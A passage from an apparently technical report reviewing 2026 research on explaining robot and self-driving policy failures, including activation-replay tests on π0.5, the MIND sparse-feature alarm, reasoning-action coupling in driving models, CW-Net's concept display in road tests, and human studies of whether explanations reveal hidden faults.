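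Grant and colleagues describe the 99.6% as a share of episodes, but their formula compares movements step by step and excludes steps where the movement is about equally similar to both tasks. This excludes few steps for π0.5 but 60% for another policy, X-VLA. The result also varies between designs, with shares of 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, barely above the 50% that would mean no preference.

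The researchers repeated the experiment on a physical arm, using a version of π0.5 trained for that arm. The arm carried out the inserted task instead of the requested one in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on air or on whatever block was there.

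Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy runs movement programs tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why small changes of layout cause failures. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that activity in the last two layers specifies where to go rather than what to pick up. These layers are so close to the output that their activity probably contains most of the finished movement, and replaying it at every step stops the arm from responding to what the cameras now show. Without the inserted activity, the same policy went to the object's new position, so it can still update the position from the image.

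Another of their results bears more directly on missing knowledge. When instructed *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a simple classifier trained on the late layers identified which kind of instruction the policy had received with over 99% accuracy. So finding a fact inside a network does not show that the network uses it.

### Instructions that call up old movements

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) left the policy running normally and recorded what it did instead of the right thing. The study changed the instruction or the scene in 381 simulated trials of π0.5. In 69% of them, the arm carried out the original task, another task from its demonstrations or a mixture of the two. When asked to put a plate on a cabinet, for example, the policy might neatly put a bowl there, as in its demonstrations. It followed the changed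 requirement, at least approximately, in 27% of trials, and only 4% ended in aimless movement. A second person labelled 117 of the trials and largely agreed about which showed familiar behaviour.

Tests with moved objects showed that the arm does not always move to fixed coordinates. When the researchers shifted the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went to the object now in the target's old place. In all nine trials that combined the two changes, the arm followed the shifted object in the old place rather than the one named in the instruction. Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects a familiar movement, which the cameras then help to adjust.

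They also looked for this selection inside the network. In 45 trials where a changed instruction had made the arm carry out the wrong task, they compared the activity passed to the action expert with the activity that each of ten familiar instructions would produce in the same scene. In 34 of these trials, the closest match was the task the arm carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22. When the researchers replaced this activity with the activity for another task, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 controls. It never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also removed the live camera information.

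Chen and colleagues then tested their diagnosis by changing the training. In the demonstrations, the instruction alone almost always determined the movement, so a policy could fit them by just looking up a movement for each instruction. The remedy would be to include scenes in which the same instruction requires a different movement. For a physical arm, they trained one policy on 400 demonstrations of a single layout and another on 400 demonstrations covering four layouts. With objects in new positions, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30 of 40. Training on matched pairs of scenes together raised the second result to 35.

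The first attempt at this remedy in simulation reduced success on the original tasks from 94% to 24%. The researchers had mirrored each scene front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, so they had come close to creating state aliasing. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, solved the problem.

The repair also worked only for what the new scenes varied, so designers can confirm a diagnosis this way and still leave a related fault unfixed. In one group of tasks, the improved policy learned to follow a new destination, and it wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. But every instruction in that group involved a bowl, and the policy still picked up the bowl when asked for something else.

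### Blurring parts of the image

Designers who don't yet suspect the layout could start by asking which parts of the image affect the movement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, answer this with an attribution method based on intervention. They make N copies of the camera images, blur a random selection of patches in each copy, and run the policy on all of them. If a is the original movement and a_k the movement for copy k, the score of patch i is

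score_i = (1 / (N q)) Σ_k b_ik ‖a_k − a‖²,

where b_ik is 1 if patch i is blurred in copy k and 0 otherwise, and q is the chance that a patch is blurred. A patch gets a high score if the movement tends to change a lot whenever that patch is blurred.

The researchers divide the image into the robot, the objects and surfaces the task needs, and everything else, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. They take the patches that account for the top 10% of total influence and calculate the share of them that falls in this last group. If there are 20 such patches and 8 lie on the wall, the share is 40%.

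They tested π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks, 18 of which it had trained on, to see whether this share predicts success. The policy tended to succeed less often on tasks where it relied more on irrelevant regions, with a correlation of −0.77. This correlation is strong, but 10% was the best of five cut-offs they tried. The mix of familiar and unfamiliar tasks may also account for much of it. If the policy fails more and relies more on the background on new tasks, the correlation will be strong even if the measure can't be used to predict which new tasks the policy will fail.

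Someone must also decide what is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues count reflections as irrelevant, which is reasonable for stacking cups, but a reflection on the floor could be the only sign that it is wet. If the designers have not thought of wet floors, the measure would count correct use of the reflection as a fault. The measure could still draw their attention to the reflection, much as the heatmaps of horse photographs drew attention to the copyright tag. The calculation takes about five seconds per decision, while the policy takes 0.08 seconds to make one, so the measure is better for investigating a failure afterward than for warning during one.

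### Splitting activity into features

Blurring shows where in the image the policy gets its information, but not what it makes of it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to split the policy's activity into separate features. It is needed because a network represents far more facts than a layer has numbers, so each number takes part in representing many facts. The autoencoder converts a list of numbers x into feature strengths α₁, …, α_m, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

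α_i = γ_i · ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),  x̂ = c + Σ_i α_i u_i.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each u_i is a direction of length 1 belonging to feature i, and γ_i scales that feature's strength. Training chooses all of these, together with w_i, b_i and c, to keep the following sum small on recorded activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i α_i.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, c is zero, and there are three directions: u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0, 1) and u₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activity (3, 4) equals both 3u₁ + 4u₂, with a total strength of 7, and 5u₃, with a total strength of 5. The penalty therefore favours describing it by the third feature alone. The activity (3, 0) is described by the first feature alone, as 3u₁. The first number is 3 in both activities, so someone who looked only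 at that number would not see that the features are different.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, present MIND, a method that uses sparse internal features to detect when a robot is failing and explain what went wrong inside its policy. For OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter policy, their autoencoder represents a layer of 4,096 numbers with 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active at a time on one group of tasks. Its reconstruction misses about a fifth of the variation in the layer's activity, so any explanation based on the features leaves that part out.

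### Names and how MIND tests them

Researchers have usually named features by looking at what activated each one most, as the CoinRun team did. MIND names them by a fixed rule instead. Its researchers first list concepts, such as "bowl grasped" for a present state and "gripper closing next" for a coming action. The simulator then marks when each concept is true.

A feature can be named after a concept if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5% of the time the concept is true. The feature must also have been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature is named after the one it covers best. For example, suppose a feature is active 100 times, and 94 of those are just before the gripper closes. If there were 1,000 such moments in all, the feature covers 9.4% of them, so it can be named after that concept.

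The name must then meet the same limits on new episodes. The feature must be active in at least five of them, and no single episode can supply more than half the cases. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included unfamiliar starting positions and a task not used to build MIND. Depending on the group of tasks, 15 to 31 features named for upcoming actions and 13 to 28 named for states kept their names in new starting positions. When the researchers applied the same rule to individual neurons or to an untrained copy of the policy, no names held.

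A name of this kind means only that a feature and a concept occur together. To test whether a feature affects OpenVLA's actions, the researchers held it at a high value while the simulated arm moved. For 12 of 14 directions of movement, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions had little effect.

In the same test on π0.5, holding the feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, the opposite of what the name suggests. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with directions trained on the labels, and they attribute it to how π0.5 represents its actions. The feature's name still predicted the movement, but an engineer would be wrong to assume that holding the feature would move the robot that way.

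### How the alarm works

MIND records five numbers for each named feature: whether it is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched on or off. Call the whole list z. The alarm multiplies each number by a weight, learned from successful and failed episodes, and adds up the results. It goes off when this score s stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the score is a sum, its difference from the average score in successful episodes splits exactly into parts:

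s − s̄ = Σ_j w_j (z_j − z̄_j).

Suppose "gripper closing next" has been active in 50% of recent frames instead of the usual 10%, with a weight of 4. This adds 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to the score. "Bowl grasped" is usually active 40% of the time but has not been active in recent frames. Its weight is −3, so it adds −3 × −0.4 = 1.2. MIND adds up these contributions for each concept and ranks the concepts. A language model then turns the record into a short note.

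Ahmed and colleagues compared this alarm with one that uses the layer's full activity. The table gives the probability that a failed episode scores higher than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the best of several variants that the researchers specified before fitting the alarms.

| Policy and tasks | Full activity | Named features | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
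| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | – |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | – |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 | – |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In simulation, restricting the alarm to named features barely hurts its performance. For π0.5, the restricted alarm caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 95% and 6% for the alarm based on full activity. The weak results for LingBot-VLA are partly due to the test, which used only the opening frames, before most of the failures with the pot had happened.

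On the physical robot, neither of the two main alarms was clearly better than chance. The best variant caught 8 of 11 failures with the pot and lid and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. It was chosen from several variants on the basis of these few attempts, so it may do worse on new ones. The operator usually stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, so the recordings contain little of each failure.

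### The early closure example

A robot arm comes down towards a bowl and closes its gripper too soon. Someone watching cannot tell whether the policy placed the bowl in the wrong position or started to close the gripper too early. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate how MIND would distinguish these with a made-up set of six features:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
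| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

The feature for closing is active, but the one for being near the bowl is not. MIND calls this an "early closure decision". If the policy had wrongly represented the bowl as within reach, the "near" feature should have been active too.

This reasoning depends on the "near" feature following the policy's own estimate of the bowl's position, even when that estimate is wrong. The simulator's labels give the true position, which presumably matches the estimate in most training episodes. Researchers could test this by making the policy misjudge the position, for instance by editing the image, and checking whether the feature follows the mistaken estimate.

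The evidence was less clear in a real failure by OpenVLA. The alarm went off 32 steps after things had started to go wrong. The instruction to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence, and no feature for a grasped bowl was active, much as in the example. But the largest part, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame and so don't indicate any particular concept.

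To check the explanations, the researchers refitted the alarm 20 times on resampled data, and the top concept typically stayed among the first three in 90 to 95% of the refits. For OpenVLA, between 85% and 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp and the movement matched the record, and it called 11 of 12 successful attempts normal. However, it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. For π0.5, it named the right type in about a third of cases in simulation and in 3 of 8 with the pot and lid on the physical robot. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. So the notes describe the record accurately, but the record often doesn't contain what distinguishes one failure from another.

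### What a silent feature leaves open

If a concept's features never activate, MIND reports that the policy did not represent it. Even this careful wording is too strong, because a feature named "bowl grasped" can stay inactive in 95% of the moments when the bowl is grasped. Several features often share a name, which makes a miss less likely, but the policy may also represent the concept in another layer or in activity that the autoencoder does not capture. On the physical robot, simple classifiers detected every listed concept in the policy's activity with high accuracy, although many of those concepts had no named feature at the point where the instruction ends.

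If the policy really lacks the fact, the reason is still unknown. The camera may not have shown it, training may never have required it, or the policy may have failed to pick it up on this one occasion. In the simulated tests of π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues deliberately caused many failures by moving objects up to 13 cm and turning them, so they knew that the policy lacked experience with bowls in unusual positions. MIND could show that the gripper had closed without a grasp, but none of its concepts stood for "the bowl is not where it was in training".

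Like the readable policies for Atari games, MIND can only name concepts that someone put on its list. If a driving policy had a feature for flashing lights but the list didn't include them, the explanation would omit the lights even if they controlled the decision. People could still examine unnamed features one by one, but they might find no feature for the lights if the policy never learned to respond to them.

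### Reasoning that the policy writes itself

Some policies write a sentence or more of reasoning before they act, such as "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". The reasoning isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so a policy could in principle describe something its designers never thought of. If a car wrote that an ambulance was behind it and drove on anyway, the designers would have good reason to think that its inputs were sufficient and that the fault came later in its processing. But the text may not be a faithful explanation, and most of the evidence from driving suggests that it has little effect on the action.

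Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving policies by editing their text and leaving the images alone. For example, they might replace "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the path is clear. Any change of wording can shift the planned path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. If a reversal moved the path by 30 cm and a paraphrase moved it by 20 cm, they would attribute only 10 cm to the change in meaning. Reversing or replacing the stated decision changed the path much less than blanking the cameras did. That comparison is demanding, because blanking the cameras removes nearly all the information a policy has. In one of the four policies, the planner receives an internal summary instead of the written text, so a weak link between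 the text and the path is to be expected.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a harsher test of two policies, using inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. In the same scene, each policy's path stayed nearly the same whichever reasoning was inserted, as long as the policy had either the camera images or the record of its own recent motion. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites work that found the opposite mismatch in a driving policy called Alpamayo-R1. Small changes to the image altered its actions, sometimes causing a collision, while the written reasoning stayed the same.

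Results from robot arms are more mixed. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) explains that DeepThinkVLA writes out the objects in the scene and the next motion, then produces ten movements based on the image, the instruction and this text. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that removing the text changed the actions in 18.6% of cases and replacing it with gibberish changed them in 22.2%, but correcting or reversing particular statements did not move the arm in the intended direction. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports that removing the reasoning from a much smaller policy reduced its success from 100% to 0% over 40 episodes. That policy clearly needs the text, but it had learned to act with text present, so its failure without text doesn't show that it acts on what the text means. Reversing a single statement tests that better.

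A policy can also drive better without reasoning better. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used 200 samples to compare an Alpamayo policy with a version that had additional reinforcement learning. The additional training often brought the path closer to a human driver's even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a policy with a second network that scores whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene, the previous step and the action. On artificial images of rare situations, this policy responded to changes 1.6 times as much as a leading existing one. A faithful explanation must be consistent in these ways, but they acknowledge that a policy can pass all these checks and still compute its action without using the text.

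A policy may also write out its reasoning less often when conditions become unfamiliar. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied robots that follow directions such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". One policy, AwareVLN, sometimes writes reasoning and sometimes outputs a movement directly. In simulation, it wrote reasoning in 12% of its decisions with its normal camera but in 3% with a lower, wide-angle one. Designers would therefore have about a quarter as much text to examine in the conditions the policy was least prepared for.

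The researchers could bring the reasoning back by calculating the average difference in one layer's activity between decisions with and without reasoning, then adding it when the policy produced its first word. At full strength, this change made the policy write reasoning every time, while adding random activity did not increase the rate. On a physical robot with the unfamiliar camera, they let the policy run normally and applied the change only once an operator judged that it had failed. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, which matches 16 and then 32 successes in 43 trials. They do not report how many of the failed runs would have recovered if the operator had let the robot continue, so the written reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

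## Whether explanations help people find what is missing

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation, whether it is a heatmap, a named feature or a line of written reasoning. Only experiments with people can show how often that happens. Most of these experiments use games or pictures on a screen, but one put a safety driver in a self-driving car whose planner had real gaps.

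### Named concepts inside a planner

The car ran CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a system that uses phrases such as "approaching pedestrians" to explain what a car is doing. Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional first described it in a 2024 preprint, and *Nature* published the final paper on 2 September 2026.

The planner has a generator that proposes possible paths for the car and a neural network that scores them. Ordinarily, the network's last stage calculates the scores from internal activity that nobody can read. CW-Net puts a concept classifier in front of a new last stage. The classifier turns the activity into a list of probabilities, one for each named concept, and the last stage has to work from that list. In simplified form, if h is the internal activity and g the original last stage, the original planner computes g(h). The wrapped planner computes

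g′(c), where c = C(h).

Here C is the classifier, g′ is the new last stage, and c might contain 0.90 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 0.02 for "close to cyclist".

The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also trained the wrapped planner to copy the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, says CW-Net's driving ability differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. Tomov works at Motional and co-wrote the paper, so this assessment is not independent.

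CW-Net's last stage receives only the concept values, c, so the concepts on the display directly affect which path it chooses. An engineer could set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, leave the other values alone and calculate which path the planner would have chosen. MIND's explanations are not guaranteed to affect its policy's choices, because MIND reads features from a policy that would act the same way without it. Concept-bottleneck game agents do guarantee that their concepts affect their choices, but they get those concepts from an exact list of objects, while CW-Net has to learn its concepts from labelled examples.

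The researchers call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful", but this claim covers only the effect of each number, not the accuracy of its name. If the number for "approaching stopped vehicle" also rises beside certain walls, the car can stop for a wall while the display names a vehicle. The guarantee also covers only the choice among paths the generator has already proposed, and a backup system may still override that choice.

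It also applies only to the wrapped planner. To explain an error by the original planner, an engineer has to assume that both made it for the same reason. An average difference of under 1% doesn't justify that assumption, because the two planners could still differ greatly in rare situations, where missing knowledge tends to matter.

### Stops that puzzled the driver

In one of the road tests, which took place on a private track, the car stopped near parked cars. For this test, the researchers used a variant in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and did not feed into its choice. The display could still have been right about why the car stopped, but it was read from the planner's activity, as MIND's features are, so the guarantee of faithfulness did not apply.

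In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov describes this as a hallucination based on the planner's training data, and writes that the explanation helped the researchers predict the behaviour and eventually resolve it.

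Removing the cone had refuted the driver's theory without any help from CW-Net. The display provided a better theory to test next. It did not show what in the scene had activated the concept, which could have been the shape of the road, some object beside it or a combination that happened to appear with stopped vehicles in the recordings. Each cause would require different new training scenes. To find out which it was, engineers would have to keep changing the scene, as with the cone, or edit the planner's inputs in a simulator.

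Kenny and colleagues left out a fourth event because the trajectory generator, rather than the displayed concept, had caused the braking. If the generator proposes only paths that slow down, the car will brake whichever path scores highest, and the concepts can explain at most why it took one slow path over another. A driver would have seen a plausible but wrong cause on the display. It was reasonable to leave this event out of a test of whether correct explanations help, but the event may be the most useful of the four for judging how often the display can be trusted.

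### The cyclist

In the cyclist test, the car stopped every time it approached the cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% on the display, and the driver became more careful around cyclists.

The caution was justified, because later analysis showed that the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and that separate rule-based systems had stopped the car. Engineers often back up a learned planner with such systems because learned planners tend to fail in rare situations. Here the backup worked so well that it hid the fault, since every safe stop strengthened the driver's belief that the planner could handle cyclists.

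Accounts of this test differ in how much credit they give the explanation. According to MIT News, the explanations revealed that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* separates the steps more carefully. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not configured to use that information. The low number prompted caution, and a later investigation established the cause.

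So the display gave the driver a reason to doubt a specific belief when that doubt was useful. It didn't show what had stopped the car. A warning light for the emergency brake would have shown that directly, without using concepts, although it wouldn't have explained why the planner had not braked first. The display also didn't show why the planner lacked the knowledge. A planner that doesn't receive cyclists in its inputs could produce the same low number as one that receives them but has trained on too few. The first needs a new input and the second needs new recordings, so an engineer who relied on the display alone could easily have spent months on the wrong repair.

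If the fault were instead an omission in the reward, so that the planner recognised cyclists but its training gave it no reason to avoid them, an accurate classifier should show a high number while the planned path still ran into the cyclist. A low number is therefore evidence against such an omission, but only to the extent that the classifier is accurate.

On held-out data, the classifier for the cyclist concept had an F1 score of 0.00, so it did not correctly flag a single scene with a cyclist close by. This fits the later diagnosis that the planner never received information about cyclists, since the classifier could not then find that information in the planner's activity. Suppose that a cyclist is close in 0.5% of the training scenes and that nothing in h changes when one is. The classifier's best answer is then 0.5% in every scene, so a reading below 1% is about what one would expect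 from a classifier with no information.

But a classifier can also score zero because it had too few examples, or because its estimates rise near cyclists without ever reaching the level that counts as a detection. Someone in the driver's seat can't distinguish a poor classifier from a planner that ignores cyclists. The conclusion that this planner ignored them was right, but it is supported much more by the engineers' analysis than by the zero score that prompted it.

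The held-out score showed that CW-Net could not learn "close to cyclist" from 130 million scenes. Before anyone drove towards a cyclist, an engineer who noticed this could also have suspected that the planner received no information about cyclists.

Whether this counts as finding an unknown omission depends on who was unaware of it. The driver did not know that the planner lacked cyclist inputs, but the people who chose its inputs presumably did, or could have checked. Tomov writes that the team used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps", which CW-Net could help to explain. Someone had also put "close to cyclist" on the list of concepts. Without that concept, the car would have stopped just as reliably, and the display would have given no cause for concern.

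### How far the road tests reach

The road tests used one vehicle, one type of planner and a few situations, some of which the planner handled badly. They show that such an explanation can correct a driver's mistaken belief, but not how often it does. In two of the four known events, including the fourth, the stop came from a part of the car that does not take the concepts as input. Four events are too few to support an estimate of 50%, but they make the case hard to dismiss as a rare exception.

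The safety driver was experienced and expected odd behaviour as part of the job. The driver could also approach the same cyclist again on a closed track to check a suspicion. A robotaxi passenger would get one look at the display and could not steer. The researchers acknowledge on the project's web page, as The Rundown reports, that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display must not distract people. They describe CW-Net as a proof of concept.

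An engineer examining a recording has more time than a driver and would probably learn more from the same numbers. But the engineer also has records that the driver lacks, such as the list of inputs, the planned paths and the emergency brake log. In the cyclist case, those records could have been enough without the display if someone had thought to check them, but the display can alert people when to check.

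With a single driver, it is also hard to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of ordinary experience with the car. Someone who has watched a car stop several times for no visible reason may become warier of it with or without a display. Separating the two effects requires studies with larger groups and a comparison condition, which the researchers ran online.

### Predicting the car from recordings

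The 2024 version of the paper reports an online study with 120 people. According to The Rundown, the *Nature* version has two studies, one with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and one with 99 people who passed attention checks. The second compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Both versions report that explanations helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events in the 99-person study.

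Speed and steering were a sensible comparison, because any extra information on a screen might make people more attentive. The 99-person study can't show whether people detected errors in the planner, because a person was driving the car in the recordings from public roads. The concepts may well have described the scene accurately, and "approaching stopped vehicle" is a useful hint that a car will slow down, whoever is driving. But the planner wasn't in control, so it could not have caused the behaviour that participants predicted, and the faithfulness of the explanation played no part in the result.

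Predictions are also a poor measure of what the driver learned in a case like the cyclist. Before seeing the display, the driver expected the car to stop, and it stopped every time. If researchers had asked "Will it stop?", the driver would have answered correctly both before and after the explanation. The explanation changed the driver's belief about why the car stopped, and therefore about what might happen if the cyclist came from an unusual angle or the emergency brake reacted late. To measure that change, researchers would need to ask about situations in which correct and incorrect accounts of the planner lead to different predictions.

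For example, researchers could show participants several safe stops behind cyclists, then ask what the car would do with its emergency brake switched off. People who credit the planner with the stops would expect another one, while people who have noticed the low number for cyclists would expect a collision. Researchers could safely check these predictions in a simulator.

The Motional experts are the participants most like the designers this report is about, but there were only nine of them. They had to predict the car's behaviour, which is easier than naming a fault in its planner. The Rundown notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

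### People who do not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested more directly whether people can find a fault that nobody has mentioned. They compared people who were warned of a possible fault with people who were not. They studied image classifiers, not controllers, and their methods are older than those in today's robot policies.

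The starting problem is that an engineer receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Can explanations of the network's decisions alert her before a hospital uses it?

To find out, the researchers built faulty networks on purpose. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays, but only those of children who had not reached puberty. A network trained on these images can learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Two other misleading signals were stripes and a blurred background. They also used knee X-rays and pictures of dogs.

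A network trained on altered images may not use the alteration, so the researchers tested whether it did. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to another class, added the signal, and measured the share that the network then assigned to the class paired with that signal in training. For example, they would add the tag to 100 X-rays of older patients and count how many the network now classified as pre-puberty. They called a network faulty if the share was above 85%, and sound only if it was below 10% for every signal and every class.

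The study examined three ways of explaining a decision. Attribution produces a heatmap of the image. Concept activation tests how strongly a decision depends on a concept that a person has defined, such as "hospital tag". The third ranks the training images by their influence on the decision, so that a person can look at the most influential ones.

The researchers then compared explanations of faulty and sound networks in different situations. If the signal is known, an engineer can choose images that contain it and check whether the explanation identifies it. Attribution and concept activation could identify visible signals such as the tag and the stripes, but they did worse with the blurred background. This makes sense for a heatmap, which can single out a tag because the tag is a separate object. If the map highlights the background of a blurred picture, a viewer still has to work out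 whether the network is responding to the scenery, the colours or the blur.

An engineer who doesn't know the signal may have only ordinary images. The researchers therefore asked whether a faulty network's explanations of these images look different from a sound network's. For heatmaps, they measured visual similarity on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and anything over 0.75 counts as highly similar. The more similar the two networks' heatmaps are, the less likely an engineer is to notice that something is wrong. None of the methods reliably exposed the faulty networks.

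The same thing could happen with the car that learned to copy nearby cars when they pull over for an ambulance. On a street without ambulances, its heatmaps might highlight the lane and the nearby cars, as a good driver's would. An engineer could review thousands of such maps and find nothing unusual. To expose the fault, the engineer would have to know to test the car in a scene with an ambulance and no other traffic.

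Attribution also sometimes highlighted the misleading signal when the network did not rely on it. For a designer, this is worse than an uninformative map, because it can lead them to repair something that worked.

### The study with 200 people

Explanations that are similar by a numerical measure might still differ in ways people notice. Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran a study in which 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves, judged networks that recognise dog breeds. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible misleading signals. Participants saw heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images, or only the network's answers. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for use, and gave a reason.

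None of the explanations helped people who did not get the warning. With the warning, the researchers found evidence that only concept activation helped, and only when the signals were visible. So the heatmaps did better in the numerical tests than when people used them. An engineer who has chosen the right image and class can confirm a suspicion with a heatmap, but that seems to require more skill or patience than the participants had.

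Professional engineers might do better, since half the participants had never trained a network and none had built the ones they judged. The study also asked for a recommendation, so it could have missed people who noticed an odd heatmap but didn't give the network a lower rating. Even so, these results weaken the case for expecting explanations to reveal surprises. The misleading signals in this study were in the training images, where a method could in principle pick them up. An explanation would show even less sign of a fact that was missing from the inputs altogether.

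Heatmaps did lead Lapuschkin and colleagues to a previously unnoticed copyright tag in the horse photographs. But the tag was in some of the pictures they examined, so people could see it highlighted and did not have to imagine it. Adebayo and colleagues are most pessimistic about a different case, in which none of the available images contain the signal.

Missing knowledge can be easier to investigate after it has caused an error. Before a car goes into use, engineers may have no recordings with an ambulance, and the heatmaps of everything else may look fine. Once the car has failed to make way for an ambulance, they have a recording of the failure and no longer need an explanation to find the scene to examine. If the camera shows the ambulance, they can remove it from the image, move it or change its colour, and see how the controller responds. If the ambulance left no trace in the inputs,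 the recording will be no more helpful than the earlier ones.

### Judging a player from short clips

Researchers can show people how an agent behaves and ask them to judge its abilities, instead of explaining single decisions. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, did this with *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping between logs to reach a lily pad. The agent observes one item in each of the four directions, such as "car", "water" or "log". It gets 5,000 points for reaching a lily pad and normally loses 200 for dying.

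They trained one agent with carefully chosen settings and two with deliberate faults. A high-vision agent could see cars from more than twice as far away as the well-tuned one. A fear-water agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river. Each agent then played 2,000 games, with these results:

| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
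|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Seeing further made the agent worse because it receives the word "car" but not the distance, so it cannot tell a dangerous car from a distant one. This problem, called state aliasing, makes the high-vision agent wait for cars that are no threat until it runs out of moves. The well-tuned agent receives "empty" for the distant car, which is close enough to the truth.

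The fear-water agent has the same inputs as the well-tuned one, but its reward is distorted and it began training without the optimistic estimates that encourage exploration. It can cross the road but won't jump onto the logs. It stays on the strip of grass between the road and the river and often gets hit by a car from there.

Sequeira and Gervasio wanted to know whether people could recognise these strengths and weaknesses from short videos. A program analysed the record of each agent's training and play, then took clips of about five seconds from the 2,000 games after training, which excluded mistakes that the agents made while still learning. The program could select situations that the agent had met often or rarely, that the agent rated as better or worse than neighbouring ones, or in which the agent's choice of action was more or less certain. Another type of video showed a single longer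 sequence, from a situation that the agent rated as bad to one that it rated as good.

The researchers kept the answers of 77 of the 82 participants. Each participant saw six of the 11 types of video, with all three agents shown side by side each time. The researchers described the agents as human players and mentioned no faults. Participants marked the regions where each player spent its time and the regions where it needed more practice. They also rated whether each player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

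Videos of only an agent's good moments or only its bad ones could give people false expectations of its performance. A mixture of frequent and infrequent situations gave them a correct impression of its general ability, and the longer sequence conveyed an agent's strategy accurately in little time. A designer who watches only a driving policy's crashes may therefore misjudge it as badly as one who watches only its successes.

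These participants could recognise that an agent was weak without being told beforehand, which seems more encouraging than the image classifier results, but their task was much easier. They could see an agent standing still or dying, while the faulty image classifiers could give correct answers until someone changed the images. The questions also listed the game's four regions, so nobody had to think of the river unaided.

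The scoring of the question about practice is also a problem. The researchers compared people's answers with the number of deaths in each region and left out lives lost by running out of moves. This excluded 70% of the lives that the high-vision agent lost, which were the clearest sign of its fault. The fear-water agent never learned to cross the river, but it also never died there, so someone who said that it needed practice on the river would be marked wrong. Someone who recommended practice with cars would score better, despite being further from the cause.

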